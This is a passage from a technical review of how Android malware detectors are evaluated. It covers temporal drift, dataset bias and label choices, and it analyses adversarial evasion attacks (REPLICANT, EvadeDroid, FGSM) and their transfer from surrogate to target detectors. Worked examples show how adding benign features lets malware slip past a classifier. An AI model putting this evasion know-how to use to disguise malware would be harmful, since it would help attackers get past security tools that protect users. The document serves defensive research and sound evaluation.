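| Google Play only | Google Play only | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Google Play only | Third-party markets only | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from third-party markets | The same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from third-party markets | Benign from third-party markets, malware from Google Play | 0.082 | 0.076 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence. The classifiers scored highest when they could use the market as a clue, and reversing the markets made them almost useless. Calling every app malicious would give an F1 of 0.18 on the reversed test set, more than twice either classifier's score.

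The APIGraph dataset resembles the third row, with benign apps from Google Play and most of its malware from the VirusShare repository. Detectors' high scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that they work well. Chow and colleagues recommend taking benign and malicious apps from the same market, and reporting results for each market separately if a study covers several.

#### Duplicates

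Unlike Chow and colleagues, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) include duplicates among their factors in *The Illusion of Success*. Removing files with identical hashes (digital fingerprints of their contents) eliminates exact copies but not successive versions of an app, because any change to a file produces a new hash. A random split can therefore put version 1.1 of an app in the training set and version 1.2 in the test set. To prevent this, Tegegn and Rubin kept only the latest version of each app, which they identified by its package name.

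Whether to remove old versions depends on what the test should measure. A deployed detector receives updates of apps it has seen before, so keeping the old versions is realistic for estimating its everyday accuracy. But recognising an update is weak evidence that the detector can find unfamiliar malware, and Tegegn and Rubin's stricter procedure is a better test of that.

#### Label thresholds

McFadden and colleagues found that malware is easier to detect when the labels require agreement among more antivirus engines. Chow and colleagues found that raising the required number of engines from 4 to 15 hardly changed the overlap between families, but it changed which markets the malware came from, with a larger share coming from VirusShare. It also reduced the share of AndroZoo's malware available to sample from 44% to 14%. They recommend requiring 4 engines.

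Any threshold depends on antivirus engines that often disagree. *An Analysis of Android Malware* examined 2.47 million malicious apps and found that no two engines both flagged more than 52% of them.

Labels also change over time. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to stabilize, and they left out apps from 2017 and 2018 partly for this reason. AndroZoo stores the verdicts from around the time it collected each app, so Tegegn and Rubin requested new ones in January 2025.

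Updated labels make the test more accurate, but they can give the classifier information from the future. If the engines took months to reach a verdict on a December 2014 app, a company training a detector in January 2015 could not have used that verdict. TESSERACT's first rule covers the dates of the apps but not the dates of their labels. A strict simulation would train on the verdicts available at the time and test against the settled ones.

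#### The choice of training year

Even on a single dataset, a detector's result depends on where researchers split the training and test periods. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. The training year may happen to contain unusually useful examples, or the following year may have little drift. Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year of the Transcendent dataset and calculated its AUT for the next.

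| Detector | 2014→2015 | 2015→2016 | 2016→2017 | 2017→2018 | Mean AUT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| HCC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

MalScan could appear to be the best of the five classifiers in a paper that used only 2017 training data, although it came last in the first two splits. DeepDrebin scored 0.18 higher than DREBIN in one split and 0.27 lower in another.

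Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive splits, which they call A-AUT. With C splits, the mean is

μ = (AUT₁ + AUT₂ + … + AUT_C) / C

Using four splits reduces the influence of a lucky year, but four is a small number. Chow and colleagues name HCC the best detector on both datasets. On the Transcendent dataset, its lead over DREBIN is only 0.01, and the four yearly values in the table average 0.70 for both. That lead is too small to establish a winner when the results vary so much from year to year.

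### Evidence from newer apps

Chow and colleagues then built a dataset that follows their advice. It has 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023, all from Google Play, with publication dates, a threshold of 4 engines and 10% malware in every month. They chose the number of apps per month using a standard formula for sampling error, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points. By the same calculation, a dataset for 2014 to 2018 would need about 390,000 apps, far more than either older dataset contains.

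| Detector | 2021→2022 | 2022→2023 | Mean AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.620 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| MalScan | 0.494 | 0.645 | 0.570 |
| DREBIN | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.531 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.580 | 0.364 | 0.472 |
| RAMDA | 0.221 | 0.382 | 0.301 |

HCC, DREBIN and DeepDrebin all did worse on the new dataset than on either older one. The new dataset differs in both its sampling and the age of its apps, so the lower scores could come from stricter sampling, harder malware or both.

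The download link for this dataset includes the name Hypercube. McFadden and colleagues' main dataset, also called Hypercube, is larger and runs to 2024, so it is probably an extension of this one. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, again attributes the differences between evaluations to five overlooked factors.

*The Illusion of Success* covers a longer period. Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors on 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, and on a second collection with 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare. They trained on two years of apps and tested on the next two, then moved the four-year window forward, which gave 18 splits in all. On the AndroZoo apps, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and every detector beat the others on some metric in at least one split. Reducing the share of malware in the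 test set from half to one tenth lowered F1 by an average of 19.7%, similar to the 17% drop in the worked example above.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive classifier that reads only the package names of the classes in an app. A package name such as App.OrderBuzz need not reflect what the code does, and a developer can change it at will. Yet this classifier did about as well as the six detectors, and sometimes better. A high F1, even on later apps, therefore does not by itself show that a detector recognises malicious behaviour. The detectors' scores also rose and fell together from one split to the next, which suggests the results depended more on the apps than on the features each detector used.

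*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 because AndroZoo has too few apps from that year. It describes each app by its DREBIN-style static features, sandbox behaviour and network of function calls. The table gives the range of mean F1 across six models that used the static features or the sandbox behaviour.

| Training and test apps | F1, static features | F1, sandbox behaviour |
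|---|---|---|
| From the same distribution | 88.5–91.6% | 76.9–85.2% |
| Separated by a shorter gap | 39.4–43.9% | 34.7–40.2% |
| Separated by a longer gap | 28.2–35.7% | 25.3–32.5% |

Performance also declined when classifiers used recorded app behaviour, so drift is not just a weakness of static analysis. But results varied widely around the averages from one test year to another. With static features and the shorter time gap, the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points for every model.

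F1 may also exaggerate how much worse the models became at telling malware from benign apps. With static features and the longer gap, their ROC-AUC, the chance that a random malicious app gets a higher malware score than a random benign one, was still between 80% and 85%. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the share of malware. Part of the drop in F1 could come from a decision threshold that no longer suited the scores, or from a smaller share of malware in later years.

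The features could also make the decline steeper. Kamol and colleagues chose the static features using only training apps from 2013, so that no information from later apps would leak into the test. But this fixed vocabulary leaves out the API calls and permissions introduced after 2013, which a company retraining its detector in 2020 would add.

### Detectors built on pretrained language models

Some newer detectors start from a language model pretrained on a large body of code or text. DetectBERT, one of the six detectors that Tegegn and Rubin tested, uses such a model to turn each class in an app into a vector, combines the vectors and passes the result to a classifier. Training this classifier only on old apps still breaks TESSERACT's first rule if the language model learned from material newer than the test apps.

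This concern about DetectBERT is an inference from the dates, not a measured effect. DetectBERT appeared in 2024, and the earliest split in Tegegn and Rubin's study trains on apps from 2011 and 2012 and tests on apps from 2013 and 2014. If the language model's training data included apps from after 2012, the model could have learned about API calls and libraries that were not yet available when the simulated training period ended. The advantage may be small, since a model can learn code patterns without learning which apps are malicious.

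The risk is greater for a general language model trained on web text, which can include security reports that name malicious apps, describe their code and list the web addresses they contact. The model could then recognise a test app from its published analysis, which a detector deployed at the time would not have had.

The straightforward remedy is to apply the first rule to all training data, including the language model's, and test only on apps published after that data ends. This leaves few usable apps, because verdicts on new malware take about a year to settle. When Tegegn and Rubin collected their data in 2025, AndroZoo had fewer than 100 distinct malicious apps for each year from 2024 onwards. Researchers can still test the detector on apps from before and after the language model's cutoff, and do the same with a detector that uses no pretrained model. If only the pretrained detector's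 accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff, information from the future in its pretraining data probably inflated its earlier results.

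## How should an attack be tested when malware changes over time?

As malware changes, the detector flags fewer of the newer samples, so fewer apps qualify for the attack, and the malware it still flags may be easier to disguise. Researchers have to decide whether to test the attack on malware from the detector's training period or on later malware.

### Random or time-aware splits

Pierazzi and colleagues used a random split in 2020, although three of the four had also developed TESSERACT. They argued that a high success rate on later malware could have two causes. The classifier might have a weakness that the attack exploits, or malware developers might have adopted new techniques since the training period that make their apps harder to detect anyway. A random split removes the second cause by simulating the absence of drift. They also considered it the hardest test for the attacker, because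 a classifier is likely to be most confident about apps that resemble its training data. They thought drift and adversarial attacks were probably related, but did not study how.

The argument against a random split is that a deployed detector always faces malware newer than its training data. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that random and temporal splits answer different questions, and that only the temporal split answers the one that arises in deployment. It calls for a time-ordered split in any study that makes claims about future performance. McFadden and colleagues also use a time-ordered split, testing their attack on malware from the year after the target detector's training period.

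The right way to split apps into training and test sets depends on the claim. Pierazzi and colleagues wanted to show that evasion is feasible, and a random split is enough for that. It can't show how much modified malware would get past a detector a year after training. A time-based split could hardly have changed their main result, though, since the evasion rate was 100% among apps without a tool error.

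Their concern about mixed causes also applies to less malware than it first seems to, because they attacked only malware that the classifier had detected. An app that new techniques had already hidden would not have counted as a success. The concern still applies to malware that the classifier only narrowly detects.

In the DREBIN example from the first section, the malware scored 1.93 and the attacker had to add two benign features. Suppose a later version downloads its message-sending code after installation, so the sendTextMessage call (+0.52) no longer appears in its files. It also includes a new library with a weight of −0.40. This version scores 1.01, so the SVM still detects it, but adding the benign activity (−1.10) is now enough to evade detection. The attack needs one added feature instead of two because the malware has changed, even though the classifier is the same.

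A split by date can't completely separate drift from evasion either, because malware developers also change their apps to avoid detection. McFadden and colleagues describe drift as partly intertwined with evasion for this reason. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) cites earlier work that treats adversarial drift as a special type of drift that depends on the deployed classifier. A collection of later malware may therefore include apps already modified to evade a detector.

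### What needs a date

TESSERACT's first rule covers the classifier's training and test apps. An attacker also needs other material, such as a surrogate model and donor apps, and any of it can give the attacker information from the future. The table extends the rule to this material. The entries marked "inference" follow from the same principle, but TESSERACT does not state them.

| Item | Time-consistent choice | Basis | REPLICANT's main tests |
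|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training apps | Older than the malware under attack | TESSERACT | From 2021 or 2022 |
| Malware to be modified | Newer than the target's training apps | TESSERACT | From the following year |
| Surrogate's training apps | Available to the attacker by the date of the attack | Inference | From 2021 or 2022, with no apps shared with the target |
| Donor apps | Available to the attacker by the date of the attack | Inference | Dates not given |
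| Moment of querying | The attacker queries the version of the detector in use on that date | Inference | One fixed version for the whole test year |

McFadden and colleagues control the first two dates in every main test, but the third only in some. When the target dates from 2021 and the surrogate from 2022, the surrogate's training data includes some of the 2022 test malware. They repeated part of the experiment without the shared apps, and the mean ASR fell only from 86.27% to 86.11%, so the overlap made little difference. But a surrogate used to modify malware from January 2022 could still have learned from apps released that December.

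The gadgets came from earlier studies, including the 2020 attack, whose dataset covers 2017 and 2018. If all the donor apps are that old, an attacker in 2022 could have obtained them. The test would be consistent in time, but it would not show how well newer benign code works. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker can keep adding gadgets to a collection as long as the target's weights don't change much.

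The timing of the attacker's queries matters most if the defender retrains the detector often. An attacker may prepare modifications against the January version and submit the app to the March version, whose decision boundary has moved. A test with one fixed detector leaves out this difficulty.

Pierazzi and colleagues split their apps at random, so they do not control whether the training apps are older or newer than the attacked malware. Their attacker has white-box access and needs no surrogate model, so the test does not have to account for a surrogate's dates.

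### Success rates on later malware

McFadden and colleagues measured ASR on malware from the target's training year and from each of the next three years. They write that they limited their main black-box tests to the first year after training because drift would otherwise inflate ASR. The table gives the mean ASR in percent over all combinations of surrogate and target. The 95% confidence intervals for REPLICANT extend about 1.3 points on either side of the mean.

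| Malware from | REPLICANT | Greedy selection (2020) | AdvDroidZero | EvadeDroid | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training year | 70.0 | 53.4 | 49.7 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| One year later | 78.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| Two years later | 89.4 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Three years later | 95.4 | 91.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 87.6 |

Every attack succeeded more often on later malware, which supports Pierazzi and colleagues' view that malware from the training period is the hardest to disguise. REPLICANT's success rate on malware from the training year may even be too high, because the test malware for that year comes from the half of the data that trains the surrogates. When the surrogate and the target date from the same year, REPLICANT's policy has therefore already trained on the malware it is tested on.

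Over the three years, random choice gained 41.4 percentage points and REPLICANT gained 25.4, which cut REPLICANT's lead from 23.8 points to 7.8. Random choice can't have become a better strategy, so its gain must come from the malware and the targets. Testing on malware three years newer than the detector would therefore make very different strategies look almost equally good, and a comparison between strategies needs malware from closer to the training period.

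The last row is also less reliable than the others because it covers only one training year, while the others average over two. The dataset ends in 2024, so only detectors trained on 2021 apps have a third test year.

#### Which malware the rates describe

These tests count only malware that all seven classifiers detect, a group that shrinks quickly with time. McFadden and colleagues report that classifiers trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 95.0% of the unmodified malware from 2024. The apps that all seven detected therefore make up at most 5% of that year's malware. If the malware is spread evenly over the dataset's four years, that is at most about 280 apps. The ASR of 95.4% doesn't cover the rest, which at least one classifier missed before any modification.

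### Misses due to drift and misses due to the attack

Attack success rate (ASR) counts only the misses that an attack causes, not those caused by drift. As an illustration, suppose a detector faces 100 malicious apps from its training period and 100 from a few years later, and the attacker modifies every app the detector catches.

| | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before modification | 10 | 60 |
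| Detected before modification | 90 | 40 |
| ASR | 70% | 95% |
| Missed because of the attack | 63 | 38 |
| Still caught | 27 | 2 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is higher in the later period, but the attack causes 25 fewer misses because the detector already missed most of the malware before it was modified. The detector missed 60 unmodified apps in the later period, compared with 10 in the training period, and the additional 50 misses are due to drift.

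The number of apps still caught falls from 27 to 2 because the detection rate is lower and the ASR is higher. If only the detection rate had changed, the detector would still catch 12 of its 40 detected apps, so the lower detection rate would account for 15 of the 25 lost catches and the higher ASR for the other 10. If only the ASR had changed, the detector would still catch 4.5 of 90 apps on average, so the higher ASR would account for 22.5 lost catches and the lower detection rate for 2.5. Neither division is the single correct one, because the two changes multiply each other's effect. A study can avoid this problem by reporting the miss rate before modification and the ASR separately for each test period.

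McFadden and colleagues report both the miss rate and REPLICANT's ASR, so the same calculation is possible for their detectors. In this table, the first column of figures is the average miss rate of classifiers trained on 2021 apps, and the last two columns are estimates calculated from the miss rate and the ASR.

| Malware from | Missed before modification | ASR | Missed because of the attack | Still caught |
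|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.6% | 70.0% | 45.1% | 19.3% |
| 2022 | 63.8% | 78.7% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 86.6% | 89.4% | 12.0% | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

For malware from the training year, the attack causes more misses than the detector makes on its own. By 2024, the attack adds fewer than 5 percentage points to the miss rate because, without retraining, the detector already misses nearly all malware. An attacker would then gain little by modifying malware to evade it.

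These estimates are rough because the ASR comes from malware that all seven classifiers detected, while the miss rates are averages for single classifiers. Malware that only some classifiers detect is probably closer to the decision boundary and easier to disguise, so the share still caught may be smaller than estimated. The ASRs for the first three years also average over detectors trained on 2021 and 2022 apps.

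### The effect of a stricter malware label

The label threshold affects ASR even when the test period stays the same. REPLICANT's mean ASR rose from 78.8% to 94.1% with the stricter label, which McFadden and colleagues attribute to a larger test set and better surrogates.

The random baseline casts doubt on the role of the surrogates. Its result rose from 59.4% to 81.8%, a larger gain than REPLICANT's. Better surrogates can't explain that gain, because the baseline doesn't use a surrogate's verdicts to choose gadgets. A larger test set can't explain it either, unless the added apps are easier to disguise. The targets also changed, because they were trained with the stricter labels. Attacking the same apps under both thresholds would show how much of the rise comes from the targets and how much from the choice of apps.

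The miss rate and ASR both rise with later malware. Switching to the stricter label also raises ASR, but it lowers the miss rate for 2022 malware to 46.9%. When the figures are combined as before, the detectors would still catch about 7.7% of the malware after an attack under the looser label and about 3.1% under the stricter one.

### Thirteen years of feature-space attacks

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (Sabbah et al., 2026) studied a longer period. It used KronoDroid, a dataset of apps from 2008 to 2020, and dated each app by its last update. The dataset's static features are 166 permissions and intents. Its dynamic features count how often an app makes each of 288 system calls, which are requests to the operating system. One part of the dataset records apps running on real phones, and the other records apps running on emulators.

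They compared three ways of training a detector:

- Same-year: train and test on different apps from one year.
- Cross-year: train on one year and test on later years without retraining.
- Expanding-window: train on all apps up to a given year and test on later years.

The attacks targeted seven types of classifier, including random forests and several neural networks, through a surrogate trained on data from the same period as the target's. The main attack, FGSM, calculates the surrogate's gradient and changes the features in a single step. It could change at most nine static features.

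Sabbah and colleagues did not build any apps. Their feasibility constraints kept static features at 0 or 1 and system-call counts as non-negative whole numbers. A vector can meet these constraints without corresponding to a working app, so the researchers present their results as evidence about robustness in the feature space, not about evasion by real APKs.

#### Metrics and results

Adversarial accuracy (AA) is the share of apps that the classifier labels correctly after the attack. Sabbah and colleagues define ASR as the share of correct predictions that the attack reverses. That definition is not limited to malware, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of McFadden and colleagues. Three further metrics compare a later year with the same-year test:

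- RobustDrop = AA in the same year − AA in the later year
- Change in ASR = ASR in the later year − ASR in the same year
- Adversarial Amplification Factor (AAF) = ASR in the later year / ASR in the same year

A small constant prevents division by zero in the last formula, but AAF is still unreliable when the same-year ASR is near zero. The table shows the FGSM results for later years, with RobustDrop in percentage points.

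| Apps run on | Features | Training | Accuracy before attack | AA | ASR | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Static | Cross-year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 |
| Emulator | Static | Expanding-window | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 |
| Emulator | Dynamic | Cross-year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 |
| Emulator | Dynamic | Expanding-window | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 |
| Phone | Static | Cross-year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 |
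| Phone | Static | Expanding-window | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 |
| Phone | Dynamic | Cross-year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 |
| Phone | Dynamic | Expanding-window | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 |

RobustDrop combines misses caused by drift with misses caused by the attack, which the previous examples separated. For dynamic features on the emulator, cross-year AA fell by 18.0 points, but the attack reversed only 0.3% of correct predictions. Accuracy on unmodified later apps was only 1.5 points higher than AA, so drift caused nearly all of the drop. Sabbah and colleagues found that RobustDrop grew with the gap between training and test years, with rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.76, but those correlations don't show that the attack became more effective.

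AAF is a more direct measure of this. For static features under cross-year training, its median was 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on phones, so ASR on later apps was typically about the same as in the training year. But ASR rose for some detectors trained on the earliest years. Sabbah and colleagues suggest that drift may move apps closer to the decision boundary, as in the DREBIN example above, but they did not measure those distances.

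Retraining on all earlier years reduced RobustDrop for static features, although ASR was higher than under cross-year training. For dynamic features, it lowered accuracy even before the attack. To separate the effect of more data from that of more years, Sabbah and colleagues also trained on samples of the earlier apps. For static features on phones, RobustDrop was 9.6 points when 3,747 training apps came from one earlier year and 3.6 points when the same number came from all earlier years. Training on all of the earlier apps, about 25,400, reduced it to 1.4 points. But AA was higher with the small sample from all earlier years (64.2%) than with the full set (61.5%), so which detector is better depends on the metric.

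The static results also contain a discrepancy. In any single test, AA must be at least the accuracy before the attack multiplied by (1 − ASR), because correct predictions that the attack fails to reverse stay correct. For static features on the emulator under cross-year training, that product is 62.8%, but the reported AA is 49.8%. The figures summarise many tests, so they need not satisfy this bound exactly, but the gap is too large for a reader to calculate one column from the others.

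A second attack, SPSA, estimates the surrogate's gradient from random changes. Its ASR was zero in every cross-year setting because rounding the features back to permitted values removed most or all of its changes. Sabbah and colleagues warn against treating the zero ASR as evidence of robustness.

McFadden and colleagues found that attack success rose steadily as the detector aged for all five strategies, while Sabbah and colleagues found such a rise only in some settings. Differences between their attacks could explain this. REPLICANT can keep adding gadgets and try up to 20 versions of an app, so it benefits whenever malware has moved closer to the boundary. FGSM makes one set of changes, chosen for a surrogate, and gets no feedback from the target.

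## Does an app that evades one detector evade another?

An attacker who can't see inside a detector often modifies an app until it evades a surrogate, then hopes that it will evade the target too. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for three different claims:

- **Sample transfer:** an app modified to evade one detector also evades another, with no further changes.
- **Policy transfer:** a strategy learned on one detector also works against another. The attacker uses it to modify each app again and may submit several versions.
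- **An attack run afresh:** the same method works when the attacker starts again against another detector and uses that detector's responses.

Only sample transfer tests whether a finished app that evades one detector also evades another. An attack that is rerun against each of ten detectors could evade each one in 90% of cases, even if no single modified app evaded more than one.

### Why a modified app can evade a second detector

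Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained sample transfer by comparing the gradients of the surrogate and the target. Several of them had also developed Sec-SVM. They use a loss ℓ, which for malware is the negative of the malware score, so the attacker wants to raise it. If the attacker changes the feature vector by a small amount δ, the target's loss rises by about

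Δℓ ≈ δ · ∇ℓ

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly the target's loss rises with each feature. An attacker who doesn't know it can follow the surrogate's gradient instead. If the change may have a length of at most ε, the best choice according to the surrogate is a step of that length along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access the angle is zero and cos θ is 1, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps by using a surrogate. The size of the gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, depends only on the target. If the target's score reacts weakly to every change, no surrogate will help much. Sec-SVM's limits on its weights have this effect.

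In an example with made-up weights, two linear classifiers have gradients that point in different directions. Both give the malware a score of 0.9, and the attacker can add three benign features.

| Benign feature | Weight in the surrogate | Weight in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Over these three features, cos θ is about 0.55. The attacker adds A because it has the most negative weight in the surrogate, and the surrogate's score falls to −0.1. The target's score falls only to 0.7, so it still flags the app. If the attacker also adds B, the surrogate's score falls to −0.7 and the target's to −0.1, so the app evades both. With white-box access to the target, the attacker would have added only C.

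This is why Demontis and colleagues keep changing the malware after the surrogate first labels it benign. They maximize the surrogate's confidence in that label, within a fixed limit on the changes. Such attacks transfer better but change more features.

The position of the decision boundary matters as well as the direction of the gradient. Suppose the target had the same weights as the surrogate but scored every app 0.2 higher. Then cos θ would be 1, but the app with feature A would score 0.1 and the target would still flag it.

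#### The Android experiment

Demontis and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits and on DREBIN's Android data. For Android, they trained classifiers on 30,000 apps using 5,000 features, then tried to evade them by adding up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps. The targets were linear and nonlinear SVMs, two other types of linear classifier, neural networks and random forests, each trained with strong and with weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. All except random forests, which have no gradient for the attack to follow, also served as surrogates.

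For all five types of surrogate, the attack transferred better from strongly regularised models than from weakly regularised ones, and the differences were statistically significant. This is because a weakly regularised model changes more when its training apps change, so an attack on it can exploit a peculiarity that the target doesn't share.

As in the digits experiment, the more closely the gradients aligned, the more the changes chosen for the surrogate resembled those a white-box attacker would have chosen. Random forests were much harder to evade on Android than on digits. The Android attack changed only a few features, so it was unlikely to affect all the trees.

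The experiment took place entirely in the feature space, and the attacker knew which features the target used. The cosine formula fits Android only roughly, because it assumes that the attacker can change every feature by a small amount in either direction, whereas here the attacker could only switch features from 0 to 1. Two classifiers may give SEND_SMS different weights, which lowers cos θ, but this doesn't affect an attack on malware that already requests the permission. An attacker also can't calculate cos θ in advance, because that requires the target's gradient.

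### Transferring apps and policies with REPLICANT

McFadden and colleagues compared sample transfer with policy transfer, using the REPLICANT policy that selects gadgets and decides when to submit an app. They paired every surrogate with every target. The surrogates and targets each covered seven types of classifier, three feature sets and two training years, which gives 42 × 42 = 1,764 pairs.

For sample transfer, the policy ran against the surrogate detector, and the version of the app that evaded the surrogate was submitted to the target detector. For policy transfer, the same policy ran directly against the target, which returned only labels, with a limit of 20 submissions per app.

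| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy transfer | Average queries | Sample transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training apps (matched) | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of classifier | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| All 1,764 combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The average in the last row depends on the mix of combinations. The surrogate and target differ in both classifier type and feature set in 1,008 of the 1,764 combinations, so the average mostly describes an attacker with a poor surrogate.

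About 40% of the apps failed to evade the target detector even when it and the surrogate were the same type of classifier, used the same features, and were each trained on a different random half of one year's apps. An app that evades a detector may therefore fail against a retrained copy of it.

#### Unequal access to the target

The two columns of success rates are for attackers with different amounts of access to the target. In sample transfer, the attacker submits one version of each app to the target, while in policy transfer the attacker can submit up to 20.

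A failed submission gives the policy no new information, and in the evaluation the policy always takes its highest-rated action. The sequence of app versions therefore depends only on the policy and the original app, so the attacker could prepare them all in advance.

Suppose the surrogate flags the first two versions of an app and labels the third benign, while the target flags the first four and labels the fifth benign. An attacker using sample transfer submits only the third version to the target and fails, but one using policy transfer submits all five and succeeds with the fifth. Both methods would have succeeded if the target had labelled the third version benign.

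So the version used for sample transfer is normally one of the versions submitted in policy transfer. If both methods have the same limit on submissions to the surrogate, policy transfer is very unlikely to do worse, regardless of what the policy has learned. Its advantage in the table measures how much it helps to submit more versions.

Two other results support this. On average, policy transfer overtook sample transfer within three queries but not on the first, so its lead depends on having more than one attempt. Choosing gadgets at random, with up to 20 queries and no use of the surrogate's verdicts, reached 59.4% across all combinations, compared with 43.3% for sample transfer. REPLICANT's policy beat random choice by 19.4 percentage points, which is better evidence of what the policy learned than its lead over sample transfer.

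McFadden and colleagues conclude that policies transfer consistently but modified apps do not. However, policy transfer already led modified-app transfer by 37.2 points in the matched case, where the surrogate was as good as possible. The lead was 42.7 points when the classifier type differed, 36.3 when the feature set differed and 31.7 when everything differed, so it did not grow steadily as the surrogate became less like the target. A fairer test would let the attacker use a method without a learned policy to submit 20 different versions of an app, each of which had evaded the surrogate.

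The sample transfer rate is the better guide when an app store blocks a developer after one rejected upload, while the policy transfer rate is better when the attacker can scan files privately as often as they like.

#### Why the training year cost almost nothing

When the surrogate and target differed only in training year, neither rate changed. Sample transfer submits only one version of each app, so extra attempts can't explain why its rate stayed the same. The rates probably held because the classifier type, features and gadgets were the same, and most additions that made an app look benign to a 2021 classifier also made it look benign to a 2022 one.

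Success did vary with the target's own training year, whichever year the surrogate came from. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to temporal luck.

The result covers only a one-year gap between the training periods. It doesn't contradict the rise in attack success on later malware, because that rise came from how long after the target's training period the malware appeared. Here the malware always came from the year after that period.

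#### Why a small feature set hides changes

If the target detector uses the same features but a different type of classifier, each gadget still changes the feature vector in the way the policy relies on. Only the decision boundary is different, and the attacker can often cross it by adding more gadgets. But a gadget may not change the feature vector at all if the target uses different features.

RAMDA's 379 features, for example, include no web addresses. If a policy trained on DREBIN's features adds the web address of a map service to an app, a detector that uses RAMDA's features receives the same vector as before, so submitting the modified app wastes a query.

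There are 3,143 gadgets for DREBIN's features, but only 1,739 gadgets change any of RAMDA's features. At least 1,404 (45%) of the DREBIN gadgets therefore have no effect on a detector that uses RAMDA's features.

The losses were largest when the surrogate used RAMDA's features and the target used a larger set. In that case, the policy had learned only about gadgets that affect RAMDA's 379 features, a small part of the target's vector. Its changes to the target's other features were side effects that it couldn't take into account.

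RAMDA's small feature set protected the target detector only from attackers who had prepared for a different feature set. When the attacker and the target detector both used RAMDA's features, REPLICANT still succeeded in 92.5% of cases, compared with 98.8% for DREBIN's features and 98.3% for APIGraph's.

#### Why DRMD resists most

DRMD was the hardest target. When the surrogate differed from it in classifier type, features and training year, policy transfer succeeded in 41.1% of cases and sample transfer in only 4.2%. DRMD is the only one of the seven classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, and McFadden and colleagues think this makes its boundary the least similar to the others'.

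Another possible reason, based on the formula by Demontis and colleagues, is that DRMD's score reacts weakly to added features in general. Random choice evaded DRMD in only 16.8% of matched cases, compared with at least 54% for every other classifier. A mismatch with the surrogate can't explain that, because random choice doesn't follow the surrogate.

However, a policy trained on another DRMD classifier succeeded in 90.2% of cases, so effective combinations of gadgets exist, but policies trained on other types of classifier often don't find them. Both explanations probably contribute. Measuring the gradients of DRMD and its surrogates would help show how much each one does.

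#### When a surrogate misleads the attacker

The other strategies also used surrogates, so their results show how much a poor surrogate lowers the success rate. The table gives the rates with up to 20 queries.

| Strategy | Matched | All combinations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | −17.8 |
| Greedy selection (2020) | 77.7% | 65.2% | −12.5 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | −13.1 |
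| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0.0 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | −3.2 |

EvadeDroid beat random choice when the surrogate matched the target, but did slightly worse than random choice across all combinations of surrogate and target. It keeps a gadget only if the surrogate's score falls, so an unsuitable surrogate can make it discard gadgets that would have worked on the target. AdvDroidZero did not get worse across all combinations, but it had not beaten random choice with a matched surrogate either.

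All these rates are again for calculated feature vectors. The vectors of finished apps could differ, especially in feature sets that the attacker didn't use to choose the gadgets.

### Earlier evidence from EvadeDroid

Bostani and Moonsamy had already examined transfer in their evaluation of EvadeDroid and described its transferability as "proper". But their main evidence comes from running the attack anew on each detector, with EvadeDroid querying that detector directly. Its evasion rates were 89% against DREBIN, 85% against Sec-SVM and 95% against MaMaDroid, using one to nine queries. Against two other detectors, the rates were 86% and 80%.

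The same collection of gadgets worked against all of these detectors, even though they use very different features. Bostani and Moonsamy select donor apps by looking for benign apps whose bytecode contains short instruction sequences that are also common in malware. This selection doesn't depend on any detector's features, so the collection remains useful when the target uses different ones.

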